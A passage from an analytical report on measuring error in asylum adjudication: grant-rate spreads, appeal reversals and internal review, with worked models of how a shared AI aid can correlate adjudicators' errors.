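Partridge and Eldridge then checked whether the same judges were always the severe ones. For 13 cases with nearly complete responses, they ranked the judges from 1 (most severe) to 50 (least severe). An exactly average judge would have a mean rank of 25.5, and 29 of the 50 judges came within three points of that. But 26 of those 29 had given one of the ten most severe sentences in at least one case and one of the ten least severe in another. One judge with a mean rank of 27 gave the second most severe sentence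 in one case and the least severe in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient, and Partridge and Eldridge called such judges' contribution to the overall disparity "minor".

The judges' mean ranks give a rough estimate of how large "minor" is, using the same subtraction as in the example of the 20 adjudicators. The variance of the mean ranks is about 37. Chance in which 13 cases the researchers used would produce about 16 of that, even if no judge were generally more severe than another. The remaining 21 or so is roughly a tenth of the total variance in ranks, about 208. A statistic that recorded only each judge's average severity would have missed most of the disagreement.

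That fraction may not carry over to asylum. Ranks exaggerate small differences when many judges give similar sentences. Each judge saw each case only once, so the study can't separate a judge's stable views from what they happened to think that day. The judges also knew that no real defendant would go to prison. Anderson and colleagues criticise the study on this ground, and cite later work suggesting that some of the variation came from different assumptions about when the parole board would release people. To check whether the lack of real defendants explained their results, Partridge and Eldridge had looked separately at experienced judges sentencing for familiar offences, who should have needed less deliberation to reach their usual sentence. They found much the same disagreement.

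Refugee cases in Canada provide closer evidence. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) studied the Federal Court, where one judge decides whether a refused claimant has an arguable case and a second judge hears the cases that get through. The second decision therefore helps check the first. If two first-stage judges let through the same share of claimants, the one whose claimants succeed more often at the second stage is probably better at picking strong cases.

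From this, Norris estimated that judges with equal approval rates would disagree on 13.2 per cent of claimants. Because the judges approved few claimants, this means an equally strict colleague would have rejected 57.6 per cent of the average judge's approvals. Together, the two figures imply an approval rate of about 11 or 12 per cent. At that rate, unrelated decisions would produce disagreement on about 20 per cent of cases, so the judges were more consistent than chance, but not by a great deal. The estimate depends on a statistical model in which every claim has a single underlying strength that judges perceive with some error. If judges instead value different kinds of claim, the model will treat some of their differences of principle as mistakes.

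Someone who has only grant rates could borrow a disagreement rate from a setting where two people gave a view on the same cases. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) discusses doing this for judges who decide whether to release defendants, using cases where both a judge and a pretrial services officer gave a view. The borrowed rate helps only if two judges disagree about as often as a judge and an officer do.

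### What the spread implies about error

Grant rates can also establish a minimum amount of error, even when nobody knows which decisions were wrong. Suppose every claim has one right answer, and the same share m of each adjudicator's claims should succeed. An adjudicator who grants a share p must then be wrong on at least |p − m| of them. If the right share is 40 per cent, then in the pair who grant 15 and 71 per cent, the first wrongly refuses at least 25 per cent of claims and the second wrongly grants at least 31 per cent. These minimums add up to 56 for any right share between 15 and 71 per cent, and to more outside that range. If the two decide equal numbers of claims, at least 28 per cent of their decisions are therefore wrong.

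With more adjudicators, the minimum error rate is lowest when m equals the median grant rate (weighted by how many claims each decides). This is the assumption most favourable to the office, and it doesn't imply that the median adjudicator is right. For the New York judges, Fischman calculated that at least 20 per cent of decisions were wrong. If the law left a fifth of the claims open, so that either result was acceptable, the minimum fell to 10 per cent. Having no errors would be possible only if the law left at least 84 per cent of the claims open.

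A wide spread proves that there is a lot of error or that the law settles little. A narrow spread doesn't prove the opposite. If two adjudicators both grant 30 per cent of claims, they may have made no errors, but they could in principle be wrong about every claim, having granted the 30 per cent that should fail and refused the 70 per cent that should succeed. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way. When a third judge who is always right joins them, inconsistency goes up and the error rate goes down.

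An aid could have the reverse effect. Suppose it leads the adjudicators who granted 15 and 71 per cent to both grant 43 per cent, and 43 per cent is the right share. The gap disappears, and the minimum error falls from 28 per cent to zero. The actual error could still be high if wrongful refusals and wrongful grants cancelled out, as in the South office of the earlier example.

### When nearly everyone is refused

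The spread also depends on how many claims succeed overall. If the mean grant rate is p, the standard deviation of the adjudicators' rates can't exceed √(p(1 − p)). This is because the variance is the average of the squared rates minus p², and the average of the squared rates can't exceed p, since squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. The standard deviation reaches this limit only if some adjudicators grant every claim and the rest refuse every claim. The limit is 0.50 when the mean grant rate is 50 per cent and about 0.23 when it is 5.5 per cent, the American rate in June 2026.

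The spread in real offices is far below the maximum, but it still tends to shrink as grants become rare. If one adjudicator grants 30 per cent of claims and another grants 50 per cent, the odds of success are 2.3 times as high before the second. If the law then becomes much stricter and their average grant rate falls to 5.5 per cent, while the ratio between the odds stays the same, they will grant about 3.4 and 7.6 per cent. The gap has fallen from 20 percentage points to about 4, but an applicant is more than twice as likely to win before the more generous adjudicator.

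Reporting the odds ratio alongside the gap would reveal this, but only with many cases. If adjudicators decide 50 claims each and the grant rate is 5.5 per cent, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.03 in their rates. The real differences between adjudicators in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.02.

Low grant rates can guarantee that disagreement has fallen. Fischman notes that the ranges for inconsistency before and after a reform will typically overlap, which leaves it unclear whether inconsistency rose or fell. If the grant rate falls far enough, the ranges no longer overlap. The New York judges disagreed on at least 28.8 per cent of claims in 2003. If they had later granted an average of 5.5 per cent, they could have disagreed on at most about 11 per cent. An official could truthfully announce that the judges had become more consistent, although they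 might have done so by refusing people who deserved protection. An office that introduced an AI aid during such a fall would see the spread narrow whether or not the aid had any effect.

### Which effects of an aid would show up?

If the mean grant rate holds steady and there are enough cases, the spread can show whether an aid has brought strict and lenient adjudicators closer together or moved them further apart. They might move apart if the lenient ones followed the aid's advice to grant and the strict ones ignored it.

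Other effects of the aid would not change the spread. If adjudicators are as lenient as each other both before and after the aid is introduced, as in the North and South offices, the spread stays at zero whether the aid has taught them to recognise strong claims or given them the same misconceptions. Duplicate adjudication would show that they agree more often, but not which of these was the reason.

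A shared error can also move everyone's grant rate by the same amount. Suppose the search tool in the earlier example keeps missing a passage about one minority, whose members make up 4 per cent of each adjudicator's claims and used to succeed half the time. If every adjudicator now refuses all of them, each grant rate falls by 2 percentage points and the spread does not change. The office's average also falls, but if 20 adjudicators each decide 50 claims per period, chance alone moves the average by about 1.5 points between periods, or more if the mix of cases changes. Breaking the figures down by group might expose the problem, if the office recorded each claimant's group.

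## What does a reversal on appeal show about error?

Unlike grant rates, appeals provide a second decision on the same claim. A tribunal that looks at the evidence afresh could overturn refusals caused by a faulty search tool even if the spread between adjudicators had not changed. The number of reversals also depends on who appeals and how the tribunal works.

A hypothetical office refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. Sixty per cent of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, as do 40 per cent of the rightly refused. The appeal body overturns 70 per cent of the wrong refusals it hears and 10 per cent of the correct ones.

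- Appeals against wrong refusals: 200 × 0.60 = 120, of which 84 succeed
- Appeals against right refusals: 800 × 0.40 = 320, of which 32 succeed
- Reversal rate: (84 + 32) / (120 + 320) = 116 / 440, or 26 per cent

That is fairly close to the true error rate of 20 per cent, but only by luck. If half as many of the rightly refused had appealed, the reversal rate would have been 36 per cent with the same first decisions. Appeals also leave more than half of the wrong refusals in place, because 80 of the wrongly refused applicants never appeal and another 36 lose their appeals. Of the 116 reversals, 32 undo a correct decision.

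In general, if w is the share of refusals that are wrong,

reversal rate = (w·a₁·s₁ + (1 − w)·a₂·s₂) / (w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₂)

Here a₁ and s₁ are the appeal rate and success rate for wrong refusals, and a₂ and s₂ are the same rates for correct ones. An office knows its reversal rate and how many people appealed, but it doesn't know any of the five quantities on the right-hand side, so it can't calculate w without assumptions about the other four.

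### Who gets as far as a decision

A claimant who wins has no reason to appeal, so where only claimants can appeal, the appeal body rarely sees a wrongful grant. An aid that made adjudicators too generous would add errors that the reversal rate doesn't measure, and could even raise the rate. If the aid turned 100 of the right refusals in the example into wrongful grants, the reversal rate would rise from 26 to 28 per cent, because wrong refusals would make up a larger share of the remaining refusals. Someone watching the rate might conclude that the office had become too strict. In the United States either side can appeal an immigration judge's decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals, so some grants are reviewed, but only those the government chooses to appeal.

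Many people with good grounds for an appeal never bring one. In *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, David Hausman used an internal government database to compare American immigration judges at the same court. Some were up to three times as likely as their colleagues to order deportation, yet the Board of Immigration Appeals and the federal courts were no more likely to reverse the harsher judges' orders. Harsher judges more often ordered people deported before they had found a lawyer or applied for relief, and people without lawyers rarely appeal.

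Suppose a judge wrongly orders ten people deported. All ten have lawyers and appeal, and seven win. A harsher judge wrongly orders 30 people deported, 20 of them before they have found a lawyer. Only the other ten appeal, and again seven win. Both judges have a reversal rate of 70 per cent, although the second made three times as many mistakes.

Hausman's data covered deportation orders of all kinds, so the effect may be weaker among people who have managed to file an asylum claim. The American rule of July 2026, which could lead judges to deny some claims without a hearing, might make it stronger. Hausman proposes, among other things, that the Board hear a random sample of cases in addition to those that people appeal. In the example, a random sample of 100 refusals would contain about 20 wrong ones, regardless of who had a lawyer. This would remove the selection problem, although the Board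 could still misjudge the cases.

Some appeals end without a decision. In Britain, the tribunal decided only 49 per cent of the asylum appeals that concluded between July and September 2025, and 39 per cent of those it decided succeeded, according to official figures cited in the Substack post *A quick one from me on the stats*. Recorded successes therefore made up about 19 per cent of concluded appeals. An appeal can end early because the claimant gives up or because the Home Office withdraws its refusal. If officials withdraw the refusals they can't defend, those errors never count as reversals. Annual totals are also approximate, because the tribunal publishes outcomes only as percentages. The Asylum Information Database's *Overview of statistical practice* estimates the numbers for 2025 by averaging the quarterly figures.

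### What the appeal body decides

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first adjudicator made a mistake. A claimant might bring a medical report that the adjudicator never saw, or there might have been a coup in the claimant's country since the refusal. A tribunal that can consider such things will overturn some refusals that were right on the evidence available at the time.

Other appeal bodies have a narrower job. Canada's Federal Court reviews the Immigration and Refugee Board's refusals of refugee claims. Norris (2018), in *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, explains that the court's judges ask whether a refusal was reasonable, not whether it was correct. They would not normally consider a death-threat letter submitted as new evidence. But they might overturn a refusal because the adjudicator took too little testimony, even if they doubted that the claimant was a refugee. If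 the claimant wins, the claim usually goes back to the Board, where a different member decides it again and may also refuse it.

American federal courts must accept the Board of Immigration Appeals' findings of fact unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to conclude otherwise. *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases* argues that judges' specialisation and ideology also influence these courts' decisions. A low reversal rate there might mean that the Board made few mistakes, or that it made many that were not glaring enough for a court to correct.

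Appeal adjudicators differ from one another, as first-level adjudicators do. The refugee-law scholar Sean Rehaag told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that one member of the Refugee Appeal Division granted 8.2 per cent of appeals in 2017 and another granted 61 per cent. Differences between their cases may explain some of that gap. Even so, one member might well overturn a refusal that the other would uphold.

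### The American Board before and after 2002

The appeal body can also change much faster than the decisions it reviews. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that applicants' success before the Board of Immigration Appeals fell steeply after 2001. Three-member panels issued about 9,000 asylum decisions in 1998 but only 1,100 in 2005, by which time single members were issuing some 16,000 a year. When a single member affirmed a judge's decision without giving reasons, the result favoured the applicant in about 3 per cent of cases. When a single member wrote a short opinion, the figure was 25 per cent in 2003 but later fell below 10 per cent.

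The remaining panels favoured applicants 64 per cent of the time in 2003–2005, up from about a third before the changes. The rise was probably a selection effect. Under the new rules, one reason for sending a case to a panel was that the immigration judge's decision might need reversing, so the panels received more of the strong appeals.

The Attorney General had also told the Board to clear a backlog of 55,000 cases in 180 days. Human Rights First, a campaign group, calculated that each member would have to decide a case every 15 minutes. Between 2001 and 2002, success rates fell for applicants from all fifteen of the main refugee-producing countries in the study, by between 25 per cent (Ethiopia) and 82 per cent (Venezuela). Immigration judges can't plausibly have improved that much in one year on cases from all of those countries. The new rules had also removed most of the Board's power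 to review facts afresh, so some of the fall reflects a narrower test as well as faster work. Having a lawyer for the appeal gave applicants little protection. Between 2001 and 2005, the success rate fell from 43 to 13 per cent for applicants with a lawyer and from 26 to 6 per cent for those without.

The Board is changing again. In April 2025 the government issued a rule reducing its size, which the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies addresses in its *BIA Reduction IFR Comment* (2025), and in February 2026 it issued another on the Board's appeal procedures. The Center, which campaigns for refugees, opposes the later rule as unlawful in its *Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR* (2026). A group of law professors had already complained to the Supreme Court, in the *Immigration Law Professors Amicus Brief* (2025), that single members decide most of the Board's cases, often without a written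 decision. Comparisons of American reversal rates from 2024 and 2026 will have to allow for changes to the Board as well as the large turnover of immigration judges.

### Two judges on one claim

Canada's Federal Court offers a rare chance to learn something about accuracy from a second decision. Norris studied refusals from 1995 to 2012, when about 65 per cent of refused claimants applied to the Court. One judge reads the papers and picks out the arguable cases, which usually go to a different judge for a hearing. The Court assigns judges more or less at random at both stages, and the judges Norris spoke to said hearing judges rarely look up who let the case through.

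In Norris's model, first-stage judge j lets claimant i through if

rᵢ > γⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here rᵢ is the strength of the case, γⱼ is the judge's threshold, and eᵢⱼ is the judge's error in reading the case. A lenient judge has a low threshold. A consistent judge makes small errors, so the standard deviation of e is small. We can distinguish leniency from consistency using results at the hearing, but not using approval rates.

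Suppose that judges A and B each receive 1,000 files, of which 200 are strong and 800 are weak, and that each lets 140 through. A's selection includes 100 strong files and B's only 50. At the hearing, other judges approve 60 per cent of the strong cases and 20 per cent of the weak ones. Of the claimants A let through, 68 (49 per cent) win, compared with 48 (34 per cent) of B's. A researcher who doesn't know which files were strong can still see from these rates that A chose better. The comparison works even if the hearing judges make many mistakes, as long as they approve strong cases more often than weak ones and don't repeat A's or B's errors.

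This comparison works only for judges with similar approval rates. To extend it to other judges, Norris used the timing of decisions, assuming that a hearing at lunchtime or late in the week might make judges stricter but not less accurate. This assumption is debatable, since tired judges may also be more careless. Norris found no significant effect of timing on the size of errors, although the lunchtime estimate was very imprecise. The main results were similar without the timing data.

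First-stage judges let 14 per cent of claimants through, and 44 per cent of those won at the hearing, so about 6 per cent of applications succeeded. The median first-stage judge's errors had a standard deviation of 1.08, compared with 1 for the strength of the cases. The estimate that equally strict judges would disagree on 13.2 per cent of claimants assumes that their errors were independent. Without that assumption, the figure might be as low as 3.6 per cent.

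Norris thinks the higher figure is more realistic. If judges' legal philosophies explained much of the disagreement, some pairs of like-minded judges should have agreed more often than the model predicted, but a statistical test found no clear sign of that. Across all pairs, including those with different approval rates, judges would disagree on 23.1 per cent of claimants, compared with 8 per cent if they differed only in leniency. Leniency therefore explained the smaller part of the disagreement, much as Partridge and Eldridge found among American sentencing judges.

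Norris also estimated that if every claimant had received a hearing, the Court would have overturned 19.4 per cent, instead of 6 per cent, of the refusals that reached it. One unusually lenient judge's record provides a rough check. That judge granted hearings to about two-thirds of claimants, and 27.4 per cent of those won, so at least 18 per cent of all that judge's claimants would have won at a hearing.

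Poor selection explains only part of the gap between 6 and 19.4 per cent. Even if first-stage judges had perfectly identified the strongest 14 per cent of applications, only 8 or 9 per cent of all applications would have succeeded, because so few claimants got a hearing. Norris cautions that 19.4 per cent is not a forecast. Hearing everyone would mean about seven times as many hearings, and judges might decide them differently.

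This reasoning assumes that the two judges make independent mistakes. Norris allowed for cases in which the same judge handled both stages, since the judge might misread a file the same way twice. A shared AI summary could create the same problem for every pair of judges. Suppose misleading summaries had made the 40 weak cases that judge A let through look strong. A hearing judge who relied on the same summaries would treat all 140 cases as strong and approve 60 per cent of them. The success rate of A's claimants would rise from 49 to 60 per cent, although A had chosen no better. The model's estimate of case strength would include the summaries' errors, and A would appear to have become more consistent.

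### Checks inside the office

Offices also review their own decisions, which gives a measure of error that doesn't depend on who appeals. The Home Office scores a sample of its asylum decisions from QS1 to QS5 and counts only QS5 as incorrect. Decisions scored QS3 or QS4 go back to the adjudicator for correction but still count as correct. In each of the past two years, 6 per cent of the sample was counted as incorrect, a figure that *A quick one from me on the stats* calls "unrealistically generous" given how many appeals succeed.

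The 6 per cent refers to a sample of decisions and the 39 per cent to appeals that the tribunal decided, so the two needn't match, but they are still hard to reconcile. If only 60 of the 1,000 refusals in the example were wrong, and all 60 applicants appealed and won, the reversal rate would be 22 per cent with everything else unchanged. For the rate to reach 39 per cent, the tribunal would also have to overturn 29 per cent of the correct refusals it heard. New evidence might explain some of those reversals, but the Home Office's definition of a correct decision probably explains part of the gap too.

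The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes about veterans' benefits, reported an almost identical figure, claiming to be 94 per cent accurate (Medical Xpress, *New research finds flaws in veterans claims system*, 2019). Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues tested the review programme behind such figures in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The Board had randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of judges' draft opinions for review by staff attorneys, who wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts were comparable. If the reviewers had been catching the errors that mattered on appeal, the higher court should have sent back a smaller share of the reviewed decisions than of the unreviewed ones.

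The review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands (cases that the court sends back), and the estimates were precise enough to make a large hidden benefit unlikely. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme probably failed by design, because reporting a high accuracy figure conflicted with correcting errors. One of them, David Ames, called the accuracy figure "essentially arbitrary". He had been chief of the office that ran the reviews, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans claims system*.

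The Board now checks a random sample of drafts each month and monitors how its decisions fare in the higher court. Using both sources is sensible, but the GAO found that the Board had not fully assessed the causes of common errors. Neither an accuracy score nor a reversal rate would identify a cause such as a faulty search tool.

### When the appeal body relies on the same summary

Suppose the office with 1,000 refusals adopts an aid whose country summary leaves out a danger to one group. Wrong refusals rise from 200 to 250. The appeal body relies on the same summary, so it overturns 45 per cent of the wrong refusals that reach it, down from 70 per cent. The table compares this case with one in which the aid is flawed but the appeal body does its own research, and one in which a good aid reduces wrong refusals to 140. The other rates stay the same.

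| | No aid | Flawed aid, same summary on appeal | Flawed aid, independent appeal | Good aid, independent appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 250 | 250 | 140 |
| Appeals | 440 | 450 | 450 | 428 |
| Successful appeals | 116 | 98 | 135 | 93 |
| Reversal rate | 26% | 22% | 30% | 22% |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 116 | 183 | 145 | 81 |

An independent appeal body would have given some warning, because the reversal rate would have risen to 30 per cent. When the appeal body relies on the same summary, the rate falls to 22 per cent, as it would with the good aid, but more than twice as many wrongly refused people would be left without protection.

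An omission in the software's summary can survive an appeal even if the appeal body doesn't use the software. The adjudicator's refusal letter might repeat the summary, and a busy judge might accept the letter's account of the country. A judge who checked the original reports, or received an expert report from the claimant's lawyer, would be more likely to notice the omission. This suggests that the error would survive more often when claimants have no lawyer.

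In Britain the two levels may soon move closer together. The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which was before Parliament in the summer of 2026, would replace the current tribunal chamber with an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority (Bell 2026, *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (Part 1)*). Johnson's *Immigration* (2026) describes the authority as a body within the Home Office. The government says its adjudicators will be independent of the executive. The Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, objects that they would not need legal qualifications (EIN, *Bar Council warns against Government plan to replace judge-led immigration appeals system*). Being in the same department could make it easier for the authority to share the Home Office's AI tools, though that alone wouldn't oblige it to use them.

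The reforms will also complicate comparisons over time. Appeals lodged from 12 August 2026 follow a new timetable while older ones don't, and Dingley, an immigration barrister, points out that the new authority would create a third category. According to a government statement in Westminster Brief's *Immigration and Asylum*, the tribunal had a backlog of 151,767 cases of all kinds in March 2026 and took 61 weeks on average to resolve an appeal. A typical appeal that ended that month had therefore begun before the Home Office's search tool came into general use.

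## What happens when every adjudicator reads the same AI output?

The North and South offices in the earlier example ended up with the same level of disagreement, although one had become more accurate and the other less. The same thing can happen with other numbers, and a small model with invented values shows why.

### A model of a shared aid

Suppose each claim has a true strength. An adjudicator working alone judges it with two errors:

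unaided judgement = true strength + shared human error + personal error

The shared human error is the same for every adjudicator who reads the claim, perhaps because they all trust the same outdated country report. It averages zero across claims and has a variance of 1. Personal error differs between adjudicators, also averages zero, and has a variance of 3. An adjudicator's mean squared error is the sum of the two variances, which is 4, and a quarter of it is shared.

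The office then introduces an AI aid that estimates each claim's strength. The estimate has a bias b, which is its average error over all claims, and case errors around that average with variance v. Every adjudicator sees the same estimate and gives it a weight w between 0 and 1:

aided judgement = (1 − w) × unaided judgement + w × AI estimate

On any one claim, adjudicators now differ only through their personal errors, each multiplied by 1 − w. If all the errors are independent of one another:

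- Disagreement (the variance between adjudicators on the same claim) = (1 − w)² × 3
- Shared error = (1 − w)² × 1 + w² × (b² + v)
- Total squared error = disagreement + shared error

Disagreement falls to (1 − w)² times its original level however accurate the AI is, because neither b nor v appears in the formula for it. If part of the personal error is a general tendency to be strict or lenient, that tendency shrinks too, so the spread in grant rates will usually narrow.

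The table gives the results when adjudicators weigh the AI's estimate and their own view equally (w = 0.5).

| | No aid | Good AI | Middling AI | Bad AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's bias | – | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI's case error variance | – | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Disagreement | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shared error | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| Total squared error | 4 | 1.25 | 3 | 6 |
| Shared part of the total | 25% | 40% | 75% | 88% |

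The amount of shared error distinguishes the three cases. It halves with the good AI and grows more than fivefold with the bad one. Measuring only disagreement would miss this difference, because disagreement falls by 75 per cent in all three cases. The proportion of error that is shared is also inadequate, because it rises even with the good AI, which removes personal error faster than shared error.

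Error correlation also ignores constant bias, because it measures only whether adjudicators' errors rise and fall together around their averages. Suppose an AI has the same small case-specific errors as the good one but also understates every claim by 4. The error correlation is 0.40 with either AI, but total squared error is 5.25 with the biased one and 1.25 with the good one.

The middling AI is less accurate than the adjudicators, with a squared error of 8 against their 4. They still improve by averaging its estimate with their own, because independent errors partly cancel. At equal weights, an AI makes each adjudicator more accurate if its squared error is below 12, but it reduces the error they share only if its squared error is below 3. Between those values, individual decisions become more accurate while shared error grows.

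Total error depends on how much weight adjudicators give the AI, as well as on the AI itself. If they gave the bad AI a weight of one-sixth, total error would fall from 4 to about 3.3. At w = 0.5, the AI does harm because adjudicators trust it too much. They can't easily learn the right weight, since nobody can tell them which of their past decisions were wrong.

The assumption that the AI's errors are independent of human errors probably favors the AI too much. An AI that draws on past decisions, or on the same country reports as adjudicators, will tend to repeat their mistakes. If the good AI's case errors exactly matched the shared human error, shared error would stay at 1 instead of falling to 0.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the average biases of human forecasters and three AI models across five topics. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the two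 sets of biases correlated at 0.87. This suggests that the models inherited human biases, although five topics is a very small sample.

### One claim at every desk, or a whole class of claims

If an aid misreads one woman's transcript, everyone who relies on its summary of her file gets the same wrong impression. Usually only one adjudicator makes the first decision, so the error does extra damage only if she appeals or claims again. Suppose adjudicators wrongly refuse 20 per cent of deserving claims. If a second adjudicator decides independently, 4 per cent of deserving applicants lose twice. If both follow the same faulty output, it could be as many as 20 per cent. (Independent second decisions also give undeserving applicants another chance of a wrongful grant.)

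Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a hiring algorithm shared by all firms needn't leave more people jobless, because the number of jobs stays the same. They accept that applicants would do better with varied algorithms if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but see no reason to expect firms to hire that way. Refugee law is much closer to the fixed-score case. It sets a threshold, not a quota, so refusing one applicant repeatedly doesn't free a place for somebody else.

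An error can also affect a whole class of claims, as when the search tool keeps missing a passage about one minority. In the model, this is a bias that applies only to that class.

Britain has already had a failure of this kind without AI. In March 2015 the Home Office published two country notes on Eritrea, one of which concluded that people who had left the country illegally were no longer at risk simply for having done so. The Independent Advisory Group on Country Information (2015), which reviewed the notes, found that both relied heavily on a single report by the Danish Immigration Service. The passage on penalties for leaving illegally cited no other source. All the Danish report's sources inside Eritrea were anonymous, and an expert interviewed for it complained that it took his words out of context. Denmark had already reversed the policy change it had based on the report.

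The effect on decisions was large. The share of Eritrean claims that succeeded fell from 73 per cent in the first quarter of 2015 to 34 per cent in the second, according to the Refugee Council's *UK paves way to return asylum seekers to Eritrea*. In one case that reached the Upper Tribunal, the Home Office accepted that a man had left Eritrea illegally but relied on the new notes to depart from the tribunal's existing guidance.

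Eritreans won 50 of 114 appeals in 2014 (44 per cent) and 452 of 562 in 2015 (80 per cent), according to a parliamentary answer of May 2016. The Home Office had based the notes on the premise that people who had evaded conscription could return safely if they paid a tax and signed a letter of regret. The Upper Tribunal rejected this premise in *MST and Others* (2016), where the judges said the evidence did not come "anywhere close to establishing" it (quoted in *The UK Upper Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) Country Guidance on Eritrea*, 2017).

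The reversal rate worked as a warning because appeal judges could weigh other evidence. The grant rate also changed substantially because the error affected a whole nationality, which the Home Office counts separately.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a shared system may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes come from one source. The Eritrean case supports the claim about detection. The Advisory Group identified the problem within about two months because it had two published documents to examine. It asked the Home Office to take them down pending a review, but the tribunal's ruling came 17 months later. An AI summary that only the adjudicator sees gives outside critics less to examine than a published note.

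Even a tool that searches its documents perfectly can fail a whole class of applicants if the documents have gaps. The immigration lawyers' association ILPA, in *Evidence for the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration inspection* (2017), complained that the Home Office's notes tend to cover a danger only after people fleeing it have begun to claim asylum. For the first claimants from a newly targeted group, the search would therefore find nothing, and a hurried adjudicator might read that as a sign of safety. The notes can also leave out older dangers. Dingley covers a review of the notes on Afghanistan in which the reviewer questioned the Home Office's reluctance to use some older sources, since a lack of recent evidence doesn't show that a documented problem has gone away.

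### How many opinions is the office getting?

Shared error limits what an office can learn by asking more people. Suppose n adjudicators judge the same claim, each judgement has an error variance of V, and every pair of them has an error correlation of r. The variance of their average is

V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the judgements were independent, the average of m of them would have a variance of V/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

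m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives this derivation and notes that m can't exceed 1/r, however many adjudicators the office adds. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

The next table applies the formula to ten adjudicators from the model.

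| | No aid | Good AI | Middling AI | Bad AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Effective number of opinions | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Squared error of one adjudicator | 4 | 1.25 | 3 | 6 |
| Squared error of the ten's average | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

The good AI reduces the effective number of opinions but still makes the group more accurate, so a fall in that number isn't bad in itself. With the middling AI, each adjudicator improves but the average of the ten opinions becomes less accurate. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in simulations based on experimental data. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that something similar can happen in hiring, where an algorithm that is more accurate for any single firm can lead to worse choices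 overall once every firm uses it.

Asylum adjudicators often count how many sources support a claim. Norway's country-information unit, Landinfo, warned that foreign officials in Eritrea formed a small community and repeated one another's information. Two officials could seem to confirm a fact when both had heard it from the same source. An AI summary might then report that "several sources agree" when all of them were repeating one rumour.

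Checking one AI against others may not solve the problem, because different models can make similar errors. The three models in Spiro's study came from different companies, yet their errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent opinions. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, so three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5.

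In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items that divided them, so some of the 51 may have been defensible readings. Even so, the models were unanimously wrong often enough that an office shouldn't treat their agreement as proof.

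Hedden and Raghavan propose a better way to use several systems: combining them into one shared aid. In their hiring simulations, firms that all used the average of many independent estimates chose better candidates than firms that each used its own estimate. The benefit depends on the estimates being fairly independent, which Kohli's results suggest is hard to achieve with models that have so much in common.

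### When some adjudicators rely on it more than others

So far, w has been the same for every adjudicator in the model, but real people vary. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes earlier research in which some people discounted an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, while others deferred to it and overlooked errors they could have caught. In the experiment reported in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), medical students who had specialised in surgery were less likely than those in internal medicine to change their choices after seeing AI advice. Asylum offices have both new staff and veterans. Immigration Barrister quotes Britain's borders inspector, who thought the Home Office's country notes could "direct the user towards a predetermined outcome", particularly where many adjudicators were inexperienced.

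Grant rates can spread further apart when some adjudicators rely on the AI more than others. Suppose a strict adjudicator's judgements are 1 too low on average and a lenient colleague's are 1 too high, a gap of 2. The AI understates claims by 2 on average. If the strict adjudicator gives the AI a weight of 0.8 and the lenient one ignores it, their average errors become −1.8 and +1, and the gap grows to 2.8. If instead the lenient adjudicator gives it a weight of 0.8 and the strict one ignores it, their average errors are −1.4 and −1. The gap shrinks to 0.4 with the same AI, even though the pair are harsher overall than they were without it.

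Unequal reliance on the AI also makes disagreement on individual claims depend on how good the AI is. Take two adjudicators from the original model, neither generally strict nor lenient, who give the AI weights of 0.2 and 0.8. With the good AI, their disagreement falls from 3 to about 1.4. With the bad one, it rises to 4.8 because one adjudicator follows the AI's large errors and the other mostly doesn't. That rise would be a useful warning. If managers responded by training both to use a weight of 0.5, disagreement would fall to 0.75 and managers would lose the warning, but each adjudicator would still have a squared error of 6, compared with 4 before the aid.

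Such differences can be systematic. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) cites research by Albright on American judges who used risk scores when setting bail conditions. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose harsher conditions in counties with larger Black populations, which widened racial disparities.

Adjudicators who ask a language model the same question may get different answers, depending partly on the model's "temperature", a setting for how randomly it chooses words. ACCORD's *Assessment of Needs and Requirements* (2026), from a project run by the Austrian Red Cross's country-information unit, explains that a low temperature makes answers more consistent but not more accurate. If the model gets a fact wrong at a low temperature, all the adjudicators may receive the same error. At a high temperature, the error may reach only some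 of them, and comparing the answers they received could expose it.

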